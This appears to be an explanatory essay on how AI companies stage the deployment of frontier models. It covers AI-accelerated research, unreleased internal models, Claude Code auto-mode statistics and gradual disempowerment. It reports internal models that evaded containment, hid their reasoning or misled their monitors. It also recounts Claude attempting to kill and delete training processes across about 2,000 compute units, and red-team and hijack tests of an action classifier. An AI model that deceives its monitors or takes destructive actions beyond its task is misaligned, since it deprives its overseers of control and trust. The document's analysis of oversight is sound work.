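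These shares overstate how much AI has sped up the research. According to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR examined the company from the inside between August and October and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks at only about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to a summary by Globaia, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Most of AI's contribution comes from helping human researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

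Anthropic's own report in August was a little more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had also estimated that doubling its overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity boost it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure and disputes the estimate. It argues that progress would much more than double if staff really worked 40 times as fast, and guesses that working about five times as fast would be enough to double it. If that guess is right, a company could go from modest help from AI to much faster progress within a stage or two.

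Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much AI speeds up its progress, and they are hard to reconcile. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in its growing capabilities. The accounts could both be true if research is getting harder and AI is keeping the pace steady. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial reason to praise AI, because his company sells it.

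Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power that Google uses to develop the next Gemini models. Radar Digital is a small outlet, and the importance of its claim depends heavily on the size of that share. If the report is right, Google has given AI systems one of the most valuable resources a company can grant, without needing a public release.

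### Models that may never reach a public gate

Some of the models that do this work may never be sold. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which it used "heavily" alongside Mythos 5 for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell.

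This is an ordinary way to do research, but a company that checks models only before public release will never check Model 2. If Anthropic found a serious fault in Model 2 and switched it off, the code it had written would also still be in the company's systems, and any later model trained on data it produced might have picked up something from it. To undo the deployment, staff would have to trace and recheck all of that.

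The gap between internal and public models may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These sources say both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for their monitors. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models.

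The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But some of what they describe is already public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

Employees of AI companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. That might be the right choice for a model that nobody can control well, but internal use would then be the last stage of deployment. Outsiders could no longer find faults by using the model, and the company would never lose its exclusive use of it, as it normally does at release. Mills describes one proposal to let outsiders use products built on such models for science, mathematics or business, without giving them the models themselves.

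An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some employees doubt that executives will put safety ahead of profit. Safety checks before public release would be a poor test of whether they do, because a company can profit from a model's research without releasing the model.

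Outside assessors working inside the companies could close part of this gap. OpenAI's first four began work in November 2026. Its protocols provide for a secure workspace on site, conversations with employees, a way to settle disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. They would report incidents and monitor, among other things, how much of the research is led by AI and how the company divides its computing power. An assessor with those figures could warn that a model was receiving more responsibility than its tests supported, but someone with the power to act on the warning would still have to do so.

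### What changes while a stage runs

Even a thorough stage takes time, and the company's newer models keep improving while it runs. If ability doubles every T months, then over a stage of t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/T).

If a stage lasts three months and the ability of models doubles every four months, then by the time the evidence about one model is complete, the company may have another that is about 1.7 times as able (2^0.75).

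The four-month figure comes from METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take a person. The Next Web reports that this length had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR could measure. That is an increase of nearly eight doublings between Anthropic's models in a little over two years, so the doubling time may be slightly shorter than four months.

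METR's October estimate suggests an even shorter doubling time. If the ability of Anthropic's models used to double every four months and progress has since been twice as fast, their ability now doubles every two months and grows 2.8-fold during a three-month stage. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace gives growth of about 2-fold to 4.8-fold.

A company can shorten its stages to keep up, but it will then find fewer faults. The table uses the earlier example of a dangerous ability that takes testers 60 days to find on average.

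| Length of stage | Chance of finding the ability | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 78% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 95% | 2.8 times | 8 times |

If internal models become twice as able every two months, a company that wants a 95 per cent chance of finding the ability will have an internal model eight times as able by the time it finishes looking.

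A model that can handle tasks 1.7 times as long is not necessarily 1.7 times as dangerous. Some dangers may appear suddenly, and others may never appear. METR also measures software tasks, at which AI is unusually good. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests, and reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. This supports the idea that progress has sped up, but it doesn't establish a doubling time for danger.

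If the gate decides only whether to release the model that was tested, the results from a stage still apply, even if internal access has grown during testing. Problems arise when the company uses those results to justify trusting the model's successor, or when the successor has already begun important internal work. A company can prevent the second problem by limiting what newer models may do until tests on the older one are complete. A gate then controls the growth of internal access, but the limits also delay the company's research, which puts it at a disadvantage against rivals.

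### Permissions in daily use

Users widen an AI system's access too, usually without a formal test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Some users chose a setting that turned off every prompt.

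Anthropic studied this change in early 2026, and The Greek Courier reprinted the research as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with every action approved automatically about 20 per cent of the time, while users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Anthropic describes this as trust building steadily, but adds that some people may simply have been adjusting the default to suit themselves.

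The longest runs also grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical run stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest runs grew smoothly even when new models came out, which suggests that people had been giving Claude less freedom than it could handle.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, about 9 per cent of the time compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says they tended to step in when something seemed unusual. This is a reasonable way to supervise a competent assistant, provided the user notices a problem in time and can undo what the assistant has already done.

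Whether a clean record justifies the extra freedom depends on how many problems the user would have noticed. If a user approves 1,000 actions and sees no problem, the rule of three suggests that at most three in a thousand are dangerous, but this assumes the user would have recognised every dangerous action.

Anthropic tested that assumption with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding session, each was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

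If a real user notices 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, 1,000 clean approvals are worth only 136, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 per cent to

3 / 136 ≈ 2.2 per cent.

Real users may do better, since the testers weren't working on their own code and people tend to notice a deleted database afterwards, though they might not notice a leaked password.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automatic check examines each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. In the same experiment, the check let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers let through 86 per cent. Fewer dangerous commands should therefore get through in auto mode, unless the extra freedom leads to about eight times as many of them.

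Having people review the commands as well would have added almost nothing. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5 per cent. This is well below their overall rate, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Using one automatic check for everybody also means that any weakness in it affects every user at once.

Anthropic's decision had much more evidence behind it than a user's growing sense of trust. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system. The share of attacks that the system missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newer models with hidden instructions succeeded while auto mode was on. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems. In October, it began extending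 auto mode to most of its Claude apps, where some tasks will differ from the coding work it tested.

Anthropic's own use of Claude illustrates how much authority an agent can have. During one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of the company's computing system and to delete others, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode caught the commands, but Claude already had enough access to carry them out without that check.

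### Control that passes without a failed gate

So far, the worry has been that a dangerous system will gain too many resources before anyone finds its fault. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no system has a fault that a test would detect.

They start with why economies and governments serve people at all. Votes, laws and consumer choice are part of the explanation, and another part is that these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even people with few formal rights some power to bargain. Governments that live on oil money need their citizens less and can sometimes ignore them.

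If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, institutions will need people less. An organisation that insists on human workers or slow human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. People will still vote and own shares, but fewer of them will understand the decisions or be able to carry them out without AI. These effects can reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics, and politicians can then make further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose influence as a result, even though nobody chose it.

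An invented example shows why gates might miss this. Suppose a government department hands 10 per cent of its remaining decisions to AI each year, always after a fair trial in which AI does at least as well as the staff. After ten years, people make

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

of the decisions, and after 20 years about 12 per cent. The AI has honestly passed every trial. But each trial compared AI with the staff of that year, who had less practice than the staff of the year before, so the test got easier as the department came to depend on AI. No trial asked whether people should still be making most of the decisions, or whether they could take them back.

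A department could compare each stage with the original arrangement instead of the previous stage, and limit the total share of work it hands over to AI. It could also occasionally run for a week without the AI to find out whether staff can still do the work themselves. Anthropic's measurements of how much research is led by AI are a small-scale example of tracking the total, because they would show a steady transfer even if each handover looked sensible.

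Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weaker where people can delegate work without losing control. Shareholders don't run the companies they own, and patients rely on surgeons whose work they couldn't do. Voters might also use AI to check on officials. The argument requires that competition puts organisations at a disadvantage if they keep people involved, and that formal rights stop protecting people once their labour matters less. Both claims seem plausible, but neither is certain. Early signs of the process would also look much like ordinary automation, which makes the theory hard to test before it is too late to act on the result.

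### Slow organisations and open models

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect people to have more time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They still accept that those abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

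Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives electricity as an example. Electric motors and generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, production lines and working practices. The essay also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown a lot since then, but the number of users can still overstate how entrenched a technology is.

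The figures from Anthropic partly support them. If engineers contribute 45 times as much code and the models improve only twice as fast, something other than code is limiting the research. But the share of the research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, which suggests that a company built around AI can reorganise very quickly. Slow adoption elsewhere would then protect hospitals and courts but widen the gap between AI companies and everyone else.

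The 2025 essay predicts that people will stay in charge partly because controlling AI will make up more and more of their work. The evidence from Claude Code is also mixed on this point. Users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action, and the experiment suggests that many approve without reading. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. People may keep control fairly well by deciding what AI should do and leaving individual commands to automatic checks, as long as they still understand the plans.

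Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do the most to counter concentration in a few firms. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. A firm will find it hard to dictate terms to its customers if its rivals can download a model nearly as good three months later.

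These comparisons leave out the models that firms keep to themselves. Suppose a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, which is three months ahead of the best open model. If ability doubles every four months, the public model is about 1.7 times as able as the open one, and the internal model is about 4.8 times as able. If companies stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would have no way to measure the gap. People who have a model's weights may also lack enough computers to run thousands of copies at once.

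Open weights also make staging harder. Releasing them takes power away from a few firms, but the developer can't recall downloaded copies or watch what they do, so it loses the chance to correct a mistake. A developer can get part of the benefit with less of that risk by hosting the model itself and giving independent researchers and regulators early access, though they would then depend on the company to keep that access open.
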